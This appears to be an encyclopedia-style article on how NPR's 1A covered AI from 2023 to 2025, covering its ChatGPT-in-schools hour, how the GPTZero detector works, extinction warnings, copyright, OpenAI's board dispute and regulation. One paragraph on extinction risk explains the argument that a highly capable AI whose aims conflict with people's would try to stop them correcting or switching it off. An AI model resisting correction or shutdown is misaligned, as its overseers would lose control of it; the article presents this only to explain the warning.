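# NPR's 1A on ChatGPT, AI risk, regulation and jobs, 2023–2025

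## How 1A works and what record its episodes leave

1A is an American radio talk programme whose host questions guests about one subject for most of an hour and puts listeners' messages to them. WAMU, the public radio station of American University in Washington, D.C., produces it, and NPR, the national public radio network, distributes it. The name refers to the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech. Between 2023 and 2025, the programme devoted a number of episodes to artificial intelligence (AI), covering the chatbot ChatGPT, regulation, jobs and warnings that AI could cause human extinction.

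### Hosts, stations and money

1A went on air on January 2, 2017, in the slot that Diane Rehm had held at WAMU for decades. Her talk show began in 1979 as *Kaleidoscope* and ended in 2016, according to *Jenn White Is the New Host of “1A”* (Beaujon, 2020). Joshua Johnson, who had presented the morning news at KQED in San Francisco, hosted 1A for its first three years and left for MSNBC at the end of 2019. Todd Zwillich and then Sasha-Ann Simons filled in. Jenn White came from WBEZ in Chicago, presented her first 1A on July 6, 2020, and still hosts it. Guest hosts, including the radio journalist Celeste Headlee, sometimes take her place, so White may not have presented a particular hour on AI.

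1A started on 169 stations. Beaujon counted 375 by May 2020, and the latest dated figure is 419, from December 2025, in CPB's *Corporation for Public Broadcasting Awards $1 Million to Support WAMU’s 1A* (2025). An undated biography, Bloomberg CityLab's *Jenn White*, gives figures of more than 430 stations, almost four million listeners a week and over a million downloads a month. Nearly all the stations are member stations, meaning local public radio stations that carry NPR programmes. Many also repost 1A's episode pages on their own websites, and these copies are important for anyone trying to find out what the programme broadcast.

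The funding behind 1A became less secure in July 2025, when Congress withdrew the federal money that public stations had received through the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB), a nonprofit that Congress created in 1967. American University's student newspaper, The Eagle, reported in *With public media funding loss across the nation, WAMU has endured* (2025) that WAMU lost about $1.5 million a year, or 4 to 5 percent of its operating budget. A local trade summary, DCRTV's *WAMU Hit With $1.5M Cut As Feds Slash Public Broadcasting Funds*, noted that the cut raised questions about 1A's future, although the station planned no immediate changes to programmes or staff. WAMU then relied more on 1A. Michael Tribble, its chief content officer, told The Eagle that strengthening popular radio programmes had helped to sustain the station, and the paper named 1A as one that WAMU had concentrated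 on.

On December 12, 2025, CPB announced a $1 million grant to support 1A's production through October 2027. Some of the money is for live broadcasts and town halls outside Washington, which WAMU is to organise with other stations. CPB was already winding down when it made the grant and has since closed, as WNYC's *Rage-giving, innovation and cuts* recounted in July 2026, so it cannot renew the funding.

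NPR has been shrinking too. In May 2026, *NPR's newsroom shrinks through buyouts and layoffs* (Folkenflik, 2026) reported that the network had laid off 10 journalists, was buying out at least 18 more and meant to leave eight vacancies unfilled. Those cuts were to NPR's own newsroom, whereas 1A's producers work at WAMU. Member stations are probably a more direct risk to 1A, since a national programme needs local stations to carry it. The Eagle reported that some stations in Alabama, Florida and Oregon had dropped national programmes in favour of local reporting, but did not name the programmes. In *Rage-giving, innovation and cuts* (OPB, 2026), an NPR report that WNYC also carried, Tami Graham, executive director of KSUT in rural Colorado, recalled fearing that the station would have to cut back on national shows. Donors have made up part of the loss. Tribble described increased giving at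 WAMU over most of a year, and Ryan Howlett in South Dakota spoke of "white-hot rage-giving". At the end of 2026, 1A has its host, its distributor and most of a year of grant money left, but its future is less certain than when it began covering ChatGPT.

### How an hour comes together

1A fills two hours each weekday, and each hour normally has its own subject and guests. White described how the team plans them in KUAF's *Jenn White reflects on the craft of long-form live conversations on 1A* (2025), an interview with Kyle Kellams of the Arkansas station. Ideas come from everyone on the team, from listeners, and from questions that an earlier hour left open. Whoever pitches an idea has to be able to state the big question, the thesis of the hour, the three questions the discussion should answer, how listeners will take part, and whether there is a question for them. The team also has a rule,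 "nothing about us without us", that an hour about a community should include members of that community. White's example was policy that affects Native Americans. Applied to AI, the rule would favour including teachers in an hour about schools, for example, alongside the people who build or study the software.

Once the team has chosen a subject, a producer gathers articles and interviews for White to study, and she adds her own research. The broadcast tends to follow a regular order. The host reads an opening script that introduces the subject and the question. A listener's message often comes next, before the experts have said much, and the host brings in the first guest or two. After a break, the host reintroduces the subject for people who have just tuned in, and more guests join, sometimes for one segment and sometimes until the end. Listeners send messages throughout the hour, and the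 host reads or plays some of them and asks a guest to respond.

White told KUAF that she will drop the plan for a show if the conversation with the guests turns out to be more interesting. She sees the host as a stand-in for the listener, and says the host has to interrupt guests who use jargon or acronyms and explain the terms on the spot. She tries to keep elected officials on the point and away from their talking points, but prefers a looser conversation on what she called "more heady topics", such as health or science. By that account, an hour about how AI works would be looser than an interview with a politician about regulating it.

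### How listeners take part

A listener message can be a live call, a voicemail, or an email or social media post that the host reads aloud. The California station KVPR lists a voicemail number, an email address, a number for texts and an app named 1A Vox Pop. The Cincinnati station's page, WVXU's *1A*, also lists Facebook and social media mentions. People use the app to record answers to questions from White and her staff, according to Kinga Voxpop's *1A VoxPop*.

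Many of the listener messages are replies to something 1A asked, which fits the rule that a pitch should come with a question for the audience. Producers can gather the messages before the hour starts, and they choose which ones to use. A run of worried messages about AI may partly reflect listeners' worries, but it also depends on what 1A asked and what the producers thought would make good radio, so it can't measure public opinion as a poll would.

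WVXU lists the same number for calling in that KVPR gives for voicemails, so a caller heard on 1A may have left a recording. When it announced White's appointment, WAMU (2020) described 1A as "a daily, live show", a format that lets the host put a new message to a guest within minutes. In 2020 Chicago's WBEZ carried the programme at 10 a.m. and again at 10 p.m., according to Daily Herald's *WBEZ's Jenn White named host of NPR syndicated talk show '1A'*. Anyone who responded to the 10 p.m. broadcast was too late for that conversation, though a voicemail or email might still be used in a later one.

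The programme also repeats whole hours of the show weeks or months later. On July 31, 2023 it rebroadcast its February hour on ChatGPT in schools, part of a series with the technology magazine WIRED. The repeat included listener messages from the winter, and listeners could not add new ones.

### An AI hour from before ChatGPT

1A covered AI well before ChatGPT existed. In June 2018, with Johnson as host, it devoted an hour to machines in newsrooms. The episode description is still on the website of KUNC, a Colorado station, as WAMU's *Artificial Intelligence. Real News?* (2018). The main example was Heliograf, a bot at *The Washington Post* that had written about 850 stories by September 2017. The hour also covered whether AI could help reporters get major scoops, how machines would affect the job market for trainee journalists and, "most ominous for us", whether AI could replicate the voices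 of radio broadcasters.

The named guests were:

- Jeremy Gilbert, director of strategic initiatives at *The Washington Post*
- Nick Rockwell, chief technology officer of *The New York Times*
- Rubina Madan Fillion, director of audience engagement at *The Intercept*
- John Keefe, a developer at Quartz Bot Studio who also taught journalism at the City University of New York

All four worked in or around news organisations, and none came from a company whose main business was AI. That is a natural choice for an hour about newsrooms, but it meant that the people explaining the technology had brought it into their own workplaces or worked close to those who had. The discussion also covered problems, including a false earthquake report by a *Los Angeles Times* bot in 2017 and Gilbert's observation that automated stories lacked human voices, partly because quotations do not come as structured data.

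Gilbert's point shows how much the software of 2018 differed from what 1A had to explain five years later. Structured data means facts already in a table, such as scores and vote counts, which a news bot could turn into sentences. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is a chatbot that answers almost any written request, or prompt. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next, and it writes a reply by repeatedly making that prediction.

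1A explained it similarly. In their description of the school hour, *Know It All*, Chapnick and Remington (2023) wrote that users give ChatGPT a prompt and it predicts how it should respond. They also wrote that the underlying model "is programmed to produce human dialogue", which is a little misleading, because the ability comes from training rather than from conversational rules written by programmers. This is one reason why the makers can find it hard to predict what such a system will do.

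### What an episode leaves behind

The evidence of what was said on 1A is scattered. The episode page on the programme's website is the natural place to start, since it describes the subject and usually names the guests. It is good evidence of how the producers framed an hour but much weaker evidence of what anyone said, because the description may have been written before the conversation, and White says that conversations wander from the plan.

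Member stations' copies are often easier to find, but they vary. KUNC's copy of the 2018 hour includes the guest list, with an odd line, "Artificial intelligence guru", under Gilbert's entry. That could be a joke, a second title for Gilbert or the remains of an entry for a guest whose name has dropped out. The same copy carries copyright dates of both 2018 and 2020, so the date at the foot of these pages is a poor guide to when a programme aired. The copy of the July 2023 repeat at WAMC, a station in Albany, New York, has no host's name, guest list or listener messages, and mentions only "a panel of guests". Chapnick and Remington, who are named at the bottom, were presumably the producers. The text still dates ChatGPT's launch to "last November", as it did in February, and without the word "Rebroadcast" in the title a reader could easily mistake it for new coverage.

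Recordings are better, as long as the listener knows which version is playing. Kellams put the length of an hour of 1A at 53 or 54 minutes. WAMU's *Know It All* (2023), the February 20, 2023 broadcast that opened the series with WIRED, runs 46 minutes and 14 seconds on the site of the Los Angeles station LAist. The podcast version, which has the same title, runs 32 minutes and 1 second, so podcast listeners miss about 14 minutes, or nearly a third of the LAist audio.

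The gap looks larger for the next day's hour, on ChatGPT in schools. The podcast version, WAMU's *Know It All* (2023), runs 29 minutes and 25 seconds. WIRED's version runs nearly 48 minutes, although some of the extra time is an introduction that WIRED added. Member stations do not always have a longer version, since the one on the Boston station's page, WBUR's *Know It All*, is also 29:25. The podcast can prove that someone said something on 1A but not that nobody did, because a guest or caller missing from the short version may well have been on the air.

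Stations' quarterly programme reports are another source. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, expects each station to air programmes that respond to its community's problems and to keep a quarterly list as proof, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Each entry must give the programme's date, time and title, the length of the relevant segment and a brief explanation of how it dealt with the issue, according to Lerman Senter, another law firm that advises broadcasters. An entry can therefore show that a station carried a particular hour on a particular day, but the rules do not require it to include guests' names or what listeners said. A programme's absence from the list is weak evidence that the station did not air it, because stations enter only the programmes that they think treated an issue most significantly.

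A full transcript is the most useful record of a 1A hour on AI, but few of these hours have one. Of those from 2023 to 2025, the hour about ChatGPT in schools does. A full transcript shows who spoke and in what order, which messages the host chose and whether the guests answered them. It can still contain errors, so the recording is more reliable. KUAF treats the audio as authoritative and warns that it produces its transcripts on a rush deadline. Its transcript of the interview with White misspells her first name in the final exchange.

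## The February 2023 series with WIRED and its hour on ChatGPT in schools

*Know It All* ran from Monday, February 20 to Thursday, February 23, 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release. The first hour was a general introduction to AI, and each of the others covered one setting where people already used it.

| Date | Subject | Guests on record |
|---|---|---|
| February 20 | What AI is and how it works | None named on the episode page |
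| February 21 | ChatGPT in the classroom | Pia Ceres, Lalitha Vasudevan, Daniel Herman, Edward Tian |
| February 22 | AI in health care | None named on the episode page |
| February 23 | Facial recognition and policing | None named on the episode page |

Part one began with a script written by ChatGPT. The episode page, Haili Blassingame's *What AI actually is and how it's shaping the future* (2023), opens the same way, with a paragraph that promises "experts, innovators, and thought leaders" and an examination of AI's "ethical and social implications". Blassingame then asks whether anything feels off and says that a bot wrote it. The paragraph has no guest, example or question, and would suit almost any programme about AI.

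The health care hour was mostly about other kinds of software. Jorgelina Manna-Rea's *Where AI helps and hurts in health care* (2023) lists note-taking, searching patient data and help with reading medical images as uses of AI. Its examples include Bayesian Health, a platform that filters the data coming into a health system, and a finding by a team at Emory University that an AI system could detect a patient's self-reported race from a chest scan. This is worrying because such a system might treat patients differently by race without their doctors noticing.

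1A had billed the last subject of the series as national security, but the final hour was about the police. The description of Michelle Harven and June Leffler's *AI, facial recognition, and police surveillance* (2023) starts with the film *Minority Report*, in which a police unit arrests murderers before they kill, then turns to wrongful arrests, racial profiling and the "safe cities" outside the United States that use AI for mass surveillance. It also covers how much these technologies can curb crime, "and at what cost to our freedom". Patients and suspects usually have no say in whether a hospital or police force uses such a system, whereas students mostly choose to use ChatGPT. The classroom hour therefore discussed what schools should do about a tool their students wanted.

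### Who took part in the classroom hour

Ceres was a senior digital producer at WIRED. Vasudevan is a professor of technology and education at Teachers College, Columbia University. Herman taught English at Maybeck High School, a private school in Berkeley, California. Tian was a Princeton student who had built an AI detector, software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text.

WAMU's *Quarterly Issues-Programs Report* (2023) lists the first three guests but leaves out Tian, who appears in the transcript. It names Jenn White as host, but the words "Host Jenn White" appear in nearly every entry, so this is weak evidence that no guest host sat in that day. The report also has an error elsewhere, crediting 1A with 156 editions "totaling over 6000 hours" in three months. Each edition would have to be more than 38 hours long, so the figure is presumably in minutes.

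The transcript contains 14 listener messages, two as recorded voicemails and 12 read out by the host. Nobody called in live, so only the host could follow up on a guest's response. Several messages raised problems that 1A's description of the hour had left out, including errors by detectors and unequal suspicion of students.

### Whether schools should ban it

Chapnick and Remington wrote in their description of the hour that the Los Angeles and New York City school districts had banned ChatGPT over concerns about plagiarism. Six weeks before the broadcast, Bowman (2023) reported in the NPR story *A college student created an app that can tell whether AI wrote* that New York City was blocking ChatGPT on school networks and devices, a narrower measure than the word "ban" suggests. The city cited harm to learning and doubts about the safety and accuracy of the content.

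A block of this kind does little about homework, because students with a laptop and an internet connection at home can still use ChatGPT there, without a teacher's guidance. The policy may most restrict students who depend on school computers and have the least access to technology.

Vasudevan was wary of bans. In Teachers College's *Navigating the Risks and Rewards of ChatGPT*, she called decisions about them hard for schools but said that "they should not be made out of fear", and that the test should be whether they improve learning. Her view would still allow some restrictions, and a teacher could reasonably keep ChatGPT out of a lesson on drafting an argument but allow it in one on editing. It counts against a district blocking the tool before anyone has found out what it is good for.

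New York City reversed its ban less than six months after announcing it, according to Teachers College's *Generative AI Is Here to Stay. We Have to Learn From It*. In September 2026, Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, reported new restrictions in both New York and Los Angeles.

One listener, Anne, sent a message about adults with attention deficit disorder. Help with writing may make a task manageable for some people, though discussions of cheating tend to treat it as suspect. Educators are making a similar argument about the 2026 restrictions. Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's public schools, told Axios in *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) that technology has many benefits for students with special needs and those learning English, and that schools "shouldn't throw that out". She also said it was too early to judge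 the new policies.

### What the school essay is for

Herman was more interested in whether the assignment was worth saving than in catching cheats. In his *Atlantic* essay *Chatbot GPT and The End of High School English*, which 1A quoted in its description, Herman (2022) had argued that ChatGPT already wrote better than most students an average teacher sees. He had tried several prompts over a few days and found the results more than adequate, if not exciting.

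Herman based his argument on three groups of high school students. The first is still learning grammar, punctuation and basic comprehension. The second has mostly mastered those and is learning to organise an argument, and the third can concentrate on tone and rhythm. Herman suggested that ChatGPT might move everyone straight into the third group by handling the basics. He had always told students that they would need competent writing for college applications, cover letters and emails, and that they had to learn the rules before breaking them, but he was no longer sure of either. Some teachers planned to have students write by hand or in class. He thought this was shortsighted because it avoided the question "Is this still worth doing?"

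This argument overlooks that a student who can't yet organise a paragraph may not be able to tell whether the chatbot has organised one well, and so may not be ready for the finer points just because a machine can do the basics. Herman saw writing as a way to teach critical thinking, and wondered whether ChatGPT was more like the calculator, which saves people from long division, or the player piano, which removes the human expression from the music. The Washington Examiner soon published a reply, *No, artificial intelligence is not the end of high school English*, which called the development "not terribly new". On 1A, a listener named Jerry defended the ordinary essay question, which Herman thought might be finished.

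By September 2023, Herman had gone further and was moving his classes from writing to reading, according to *Let AI do it* (Jacobs, 2023). One of his students had spent weeks on a research paper about whaling and global capitalism in *Moby-Dick*, then watched ChatGPT produce a similar paper in seconds the day before it was due. Whether those weeks were wasted depends on the purpose of the paper, but the student had presumably learned something about the novel that they could not have learned by having ChatGPT write it.

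Chapnick and Remington described an exercise used by Kelly Gibson, an English teacher in rural Oregon who was not among the guests. Her students analyse essays by ChatGPT and look for ways to improve them. Gibson explained the steps in Business Insider's *I've been a teacher for 27 years* (2024). Around January 2023, her 12th-grade students each wrote an introductory paragraph, and she asked ChatGPT to write an essay from each one. The students then edited and criticised the essays, comparing them with their own writing. They were disappointed and found the arguments repetitive.

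The exercise keeps the part of essay writing that Herman valued, since students have to judge an argument and explain its flaws. It also depended on ChatGPT being fairly bad. When Gibson asked it about *Much Ado About Nothing*, it gave quotations from *As You Like It*. A better chatbot leaves students fewer flaws to find, and by 2024 Gibson had changed her methods. She had students write some essays by hand in class and others at home with AI, and for some assignments they had to do the research and work out a thesis before using AI.

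Ceres (2023), in *ChatGPT Has Entered the Classroom*, saw the same promise in this kind of teaching. Ceres described how Gibson went from alarm to hoping that chatbots would become "like calculators for writing", but also warned that ChatGPT can repeat or invent falsehoods and often needs guidance to get things right. The comparison needs that warning because students can rely on a calculator without checking every result.

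### How GPTZero works

Tian wrote his detector, GPTZero, over the winter break and put it online on January 2, 2023. More than 30,000 people tried it within a week, Bowman reported, and the app crashed. It relies on two measures, perplexity and burstiness.

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The detector goes through the text word by word, and at each point its model gives a probability for the word that actually comes next. If a text has *N* words and the model gives them the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

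(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

If a language model gives the last three words of "After lunch he washed the dishes" probabilities of 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. If the last word were "accordion" instead, with a probability of 1/256, the product would fall to 1/4096 and the perplexity would rise to 16. GPTZero treats high perplexity as a sign of a human writer, because chatbots tend to choose words that a language model gives a high probability.

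Burstiness is the variation from one sentence to the next. Three sentences of 5, 25 and 9 words have the same average length as three of 12, 14 and 13, but the first set varies far more. In Tech & Learning's *What is GPTZero?*, Tian described a chart of a human essay as going up and down in "sudden bursts and spikes", while a machine's stays nearly constant.

Both measures describe style and are not direct evidence of who wrote something. A person's writing can look machine-made if the sentences are plain and even. A well-known passage by a human may also get a low perplexity because it appeared many times in the model's training data. And a student can ask a chatbot for more unusual words and less regular sentences.

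During the classroom hour, 1A had GPTZero judge the ChatGPT script from part one. This was a good way to show listeners what a detector does, but it was an easy test because the producers already knew a machine had written the script. A teacher doesn't know whether a student or a machine wrote an assignment, and the main danger in a classroom is that the detector will flag honest work. Tian's own demonstration had a related weakness, since he compared a story from *The New Yorker* with a LinkedIn post by ChatGPT, and the two would differ a good deal even if people had written both.

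### How far to trust a detector

Tian told Tech & Learning that GPTZero caught more than 98 percent of ChatGPT's work and wrongly flagged less than 2 percent of human writing. At those rates, the share of accused students who are innocent depends on how many students cheat. If a school collected 1,000 essays and ChatGPT wrote 20 of them, the detector would flag nearly all 20, along with about 20 of the 980 honest essays, so about half of the accused students would be innocent. If ChatGPT wrote 100 of the essays, about one in six of the accused would be innocent.

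Tian urged caution despite his figures. "I don't want anybody making definitive decisions," he told Tech & Learning, noting that he had built the tool over a holiday break. He also said it was not designed for texts that mix human and machine writing, which he expected to be how students would usually cheat.

Two listener messages addressed this problem. In one, Jack reported getting three different verdicts from three detectors. This can easily happen because detectors use different models and different thresholds for labelling text as machine-written. A teacher has no good way to choose among them, so what happens to a student could depend on which detector the teacher uses.

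Damien's message was about unequal suspicion of students. Even a detector with the same error rate for everyone could be used unfairly. If a teacher checks only the essays of students they already distrust, all of the false accusations will fall on those students, and the results will seem to confirm the teacher's suspicion. A more accurate detector would not solve this problem, because it comes from the teacher's choice of whom to check. Checking every essay would remove that bias but increase the total number of false accusations.

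Later experience supports the listeners' doubts. Gibson tried several detectors and found that they made errors in both directions. One rated her own writing as 70 percent AI-generated. She told her students that she would not check for AI. When another teacher suspected several students of using AI, Gibson suggested asking each one to explain their essay. Some could do so in depth, and those who could not had to redo the assignment. This takes longer than using a detector, but it tests whether students learned anything and gives innocent students a chance to clear themselves.

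By 2026 many teachers were changing their assignments. *Back to school overview* (Rascoe and Shah, 2026) discussed an NPR/Ipsos poll from that spring in which four in ten teachers had introduced new requirements for how students do more of their work. Herman had called such changes a way of getting around the question, but they at least make a student's grade depend less on a guess about who wrote the work.

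### What the hour got wrong

At one point the host called OpenAI a different brand from ChatGPT, which is OpenAI's own product. The mistake hid the fact that the chatbot's maker was also working on detection. Bowman had reported that OpenAI was developing a watermark, a hidden signal that would identify text as the company's. A watermark has an advantage over GPTZero's approach because a detector can look for a signal the maker added on purpose instead of inferring the author from the style. Watermarking would not help with chatbots from companies that chose not to use it.

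The hour also repeated the claim that ChatGPT had passed business school exams. The original study, *Would Chat GPT3 Get a Wharton MBA?* (Terwiesch, 2023), covered only one exam, the final in Operations Management, a core course at the University of Pennsylvania's business school. Christian Terwiesch, a professor there, entered the questions as students would see them and graded the answers. Knowledge at Wharton's *ChatGPT Passed an MBA Exam. What's Next?* gives the result as a B to B-minus and calls the answer to the question in the paper's title "a solid 'yes'". A decent grade on one exam was remarkable for a chatbot in early 2023, but an MBA takes many courses, and much of the work is not in exams.

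Tian's on-air remark that ChatGPT produces nothing new has held up worst. He had similarly told Tech & Learning that language models were "regurgitating patterns" from the internet. Even in 2023, this was hard to reconcile with his own invention, GPTZero. If ChatGPT only repeated existing text, teachers could catch it with ordinary plagiarism software, which searches for matching passages, and would have little need for GPTZero. The remark is plainly untrue of the AI systems of 2026, which have proved mathematical results that no person had proved before.

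When 1A repeated the hour on July 31, 2023, Chapnick and Remington's description still presented New York's ban as current, although the city, which has the country's largest school district, had already reversed it.

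## Extinction warnings, regulation and jobs on 1A, March 2023 to December 2025

Much less is recorded about 1A's AI coverage after the WIRED series. Descriptions of two hours from late 2023 show that the producers wanted to discuss copyright and creative work in one and the struggle over who ran OpenAI in the other. For two programmes from 2025, only a title or a short note is available. No hour devoted to the extinction warnings, AI regulation or AI's effect on jobs has turned up, though 1A may well have broadcast one.

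| Date | Programme | Length on record |
|---|---|---|
| Probably October 24, 2023 | Artists, copyright law, and the battle over artificial intelligence | None |
| December 5, 2023 | What OpenAI's board drama tells us about the future of artificial intelligence | 46 minutes |
| August 21, 2025 | Artificial Intelligence And Emotional Intimacy | 35 minutes (podcast) |
| December 30, 2025 (podcast date) | AI and the weather forecast, with the podcast *Click Here* | 45 minutes 33 seconds |

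No host, guest list or text of a listener message is on record for any of the four, so what the guests disagreed about is unknown. NPR's reporters covered many of the same events and the arguments people were having at the time, but their stories were not part of 1A.

WAMU's programme reports for April 2023 to March 2024 list about 90 programmes from 1A, which aired ten hours a week that year. Only one of those listed, the OpenAI hour, is about AI. The reports omit the copyright hour and the July 2023 repeat of the classroom hour. 1A's podcast listing for June 27 to October 30, 2025, has nearly 100 episodes, one with AI in its title. Neither source covers April 2024 to late June 2025 or the last two months of 2025. 1A also spends both its Friday hours on a news roundup, where guests could have discussed any of these events without AI appearing in the title.

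### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. On May 30, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the "risk of extinction from AI" as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 signatories. They included OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research underlies much of modern AI.

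No 1A hour on either warning has turned up. On March 30, the day after NPR reported the letter, the 10 a.m. hour was about nuclear energy, according to WAMU. WAMU's report for the next quarter lists nothing between May 22 and June 5, so it doesn't show what aired in the days after the extinction statement. Each warning came out early enough in the week that Friday's roundup could have covered it.

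The extinction statement gives no reasons. The usual argument is that developers train an AI system by rewarding results, and can't be sure what aims the system has picked up. If it became much more capable than people and its aims conflicted with theirs, it would have a reason to stop anyone from correcting it or switching it off, and it might succeed. People could not learn from a mistake like that and try again, which is why the statement compares the risk to nuclear war.

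The signatories were part of the case for taking the warning seriously. The chief executive of Anthropic also signed, according to Michigan Public's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (2025), so the heads of three leading AI companies were warning about their own products. A sceptic could answer that such a warning also advertises the products' power and draws attention to a future danger for which nobody can yet sue. This objection applies less well to Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak freely.

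Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, signed the pause letter but disagreed with people who expected machines to improve themselves beyond human control in the near future. He was more worried about "mediocre AI" in wide use, including by criminals and terrorists who could use it to trick people or spread dangerous misinformation, according to NPR's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the 'out-of-control' artificial intelligence race* (2023). The AI of late 2026 is no longer mediocre, but Marcus's concern about misuse still applies because more capable systems are also more useful to criminals.

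Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote that societies could manage several risks at once, and that AI's urgent short-term risks included bias, misinformation, cyberattacks and weaponisation. NPR (2023) quoted him as saying that it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to deal only with them.

Hendrycks is right that the two concerns are compatible. Marcus, for example, signed the pause letter, and a pause would have given people time to work on either kind of risk. But attention is limited. A Senate committee can hold only so many hearings, and producers with one hour for AI have to choose whether to give most of it to superintelligence or to fraud. 1A's record is too incomplete to help establish whether talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms. In the hours that survive, 1A's producers chose subjects closer to people's daily lives, such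 as schoolwork, medical care, policing and artists' pay.

The labs did not pause, and went on to train far more capable systems. In September 2025, Michigan Public carried a new story about "doomers", people who think that advanced AI will probably destroy humanity. 1A's podcast episodes the week of that story covered government funding, immigration detention, cancer research and the usual news roundup.

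### The copyright hour and the debate about jobs

The October 2023 hour on copyright comes closest to discussing AI and employment. Hamilton (2023), in *Artists, copyright law, and the battle over artificial intelligence*, described how developers train AI on books, poems, photographs and song lyrics from across the internet, some of them copyrighted. Several authors had sued companies including Meta and OpenAI for using their work without permission or payment. Hamilton said this worried many people in creative jobs, including authors, musicians, voice actors and graphic designers, and asked what would come of the lawsuits and how copyright law would shape AI's future.

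The copyright hour probably aired on Tuesday, October 24, although the description and the entry in Hamilton's online portfolio, *radio production*, are both dated October 23. The portfolio tends to give dates earlier than the broadcasts. It dates an hour on baby names to November 3 and one on medical aid in dying to December 12, while WAMU's programme report gives November 6 and December 13.

Hamilton wrote that AI apps produced text, images and code "of comparable quality to human outputs". That was generous in 2023, but it explains why an artist would worry about being replaced as well as about the use of old work. In NPR's *With ChatGPT turning 1, Americans wonder whether AI is coming for their jobs* (2023), the Baltimore illustrator John de Campos objected to businesses using AI images in place of work by artists. He had also discovered that a company had trained an AI system on some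 of his art without his permission, which he called "so gross".

Copyright law is better suited to the first complaint, because training involves copying and a court can decide whether that copying was legal. AI companies say it is fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, because a model learns from a work to make something new. Artists answer that the new work competes with theirs. But even if the artists win every case, a company could pay for a licensed collection of pictures, train on that and still offer illustrations for a fraction of an illustrator's fee. Copyright does not protect a style or guarantee future commissions. An hour-long show about copyright could therefore cover the lawsuits thoroughly and still leave out much of what threatens creative jobs.

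In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train its models on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated ones. The company had downloaded more than seven million books from "shadow libraries", according to a news report that Currier, a blogger on copyright and ethics, reposted. Alsup wrote that Anthropic could have bought the books but "preferred to steal them". The company later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for the piracy, but the payment doesn't stop models trained on legal copies from competing with them.

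1A also broadcast a 46-minute programme on labour unions on July 19, 2023, which WAMU lists as *Strikes are on the rise. But are labor unions missing their moment?* Hollywood's writers and actors were on strike at the time and wanted limits on the use of AI. The programme probably mentioned this, but its title doesn't confirm it.

Outside 1A, the argument about jobs spread well beyond the arts. An undated episode from a Philadelphia station, WHYY's *AI and the future of work*, cites two forecasts:

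- Dan Schulman, the chief executive of Verizon, warned that unemployment could reach 20 to 30 percent within two to five years as companies adopt AI and humanoid robots.
- Boston Consulting Group predicted that AI would reshape about half of US jobs in two to three years.

These claims are very different because a job that AI reshapes may still exist, with other tasks. The second forecast could therefore come true without any rise in unemployment. WHYY also noted that most economists expect big disruptions but are unsure how fast or how large they will be.

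There is little sign so far of what Schulman described. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* put US unemployment at 4.0 percent in November 2026. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is small for a workforce of around 170 million, although it leaves out people whom companies never hired because of AI. Schulman became Verizon's chief executive only in October 2025, so even the shorter end of his forecast period has not passed yet.

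### The hour on OpenAI's board

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Allyn (2023), an NPR business reporter, described two feuding tribes in the company. Altman wanted OpenAI to lead the world in AI products, while supporters of its nonprofit side thought it had abandoned its founding principles.

1A spent an hour on the OpenAI board dispute at 10 a.m. on December 5. In the description, WAMU's *What OpenAI's board drama tells us about the future of artificial intelligence* (2023), the producers pointed out that OpenAI was not a technology company in the way Google, Meta and Amazon are. They asked who is in charge of the speed of AI innovation and what lessons people could draw from the dispute. WAMU later listed the hour in its programme report by title only.

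A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's business, and its directors had a duty to the mission of making AI that benefits humanity, even at the investors' expense. The board had the legal power to slow the company down by replacing its chief executive. When it tried to replace him, it found that the employees could quit and that Microsoft, the largest investor, was ready to hire them, so it could not use that power without destroying the company.

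One possible lesson is that a company can't be trusted to restrain itself once enough money is at stake, which supports outside regulation. A defender of the nonprofit model could reply that this board acted badly. It gave staff and the public hardly any explanation for the dismissal, and a board with a clear case might have kept their support. A single episode isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

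In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The nonprofit kept a stake of about a quarter and the power to appoint the company's directors. OpenAI's user base has also grown. WAMU's description gave ChatGPT 100 million weekly users, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* puts the company's total at 1.2 billion.

### Who should make the rules

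The government is the obvious alternative if a company's own board can't control the pace of AI. Altman had himself asked for regulation on May 16, 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability. The next day, WRVO Public Media (2023) carried an NPR item on the hearing that featured Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. According to the item, everyone involved seemed to want to curb the technology, and the question was how.

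Licensing lets an agency examine a dangerous model before anyone uses it, whereas a lawsuit comes after the damage. But large companies can handle the paperwork more easily than their smaller rivals, so Altman was proposing a rule that might protect OpenAI from competition. His answer was the threshold, which would exempt weaker models, but this helps small companies only until they build something strong enough to compete.

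On the day of the hearing, 1A's 11 a.m. hour covered credit card debt as part of *Life and Debt*, a series that ran in that hour from Monday to Thursday that week. No 1A hour has turned up on the hearing or on President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

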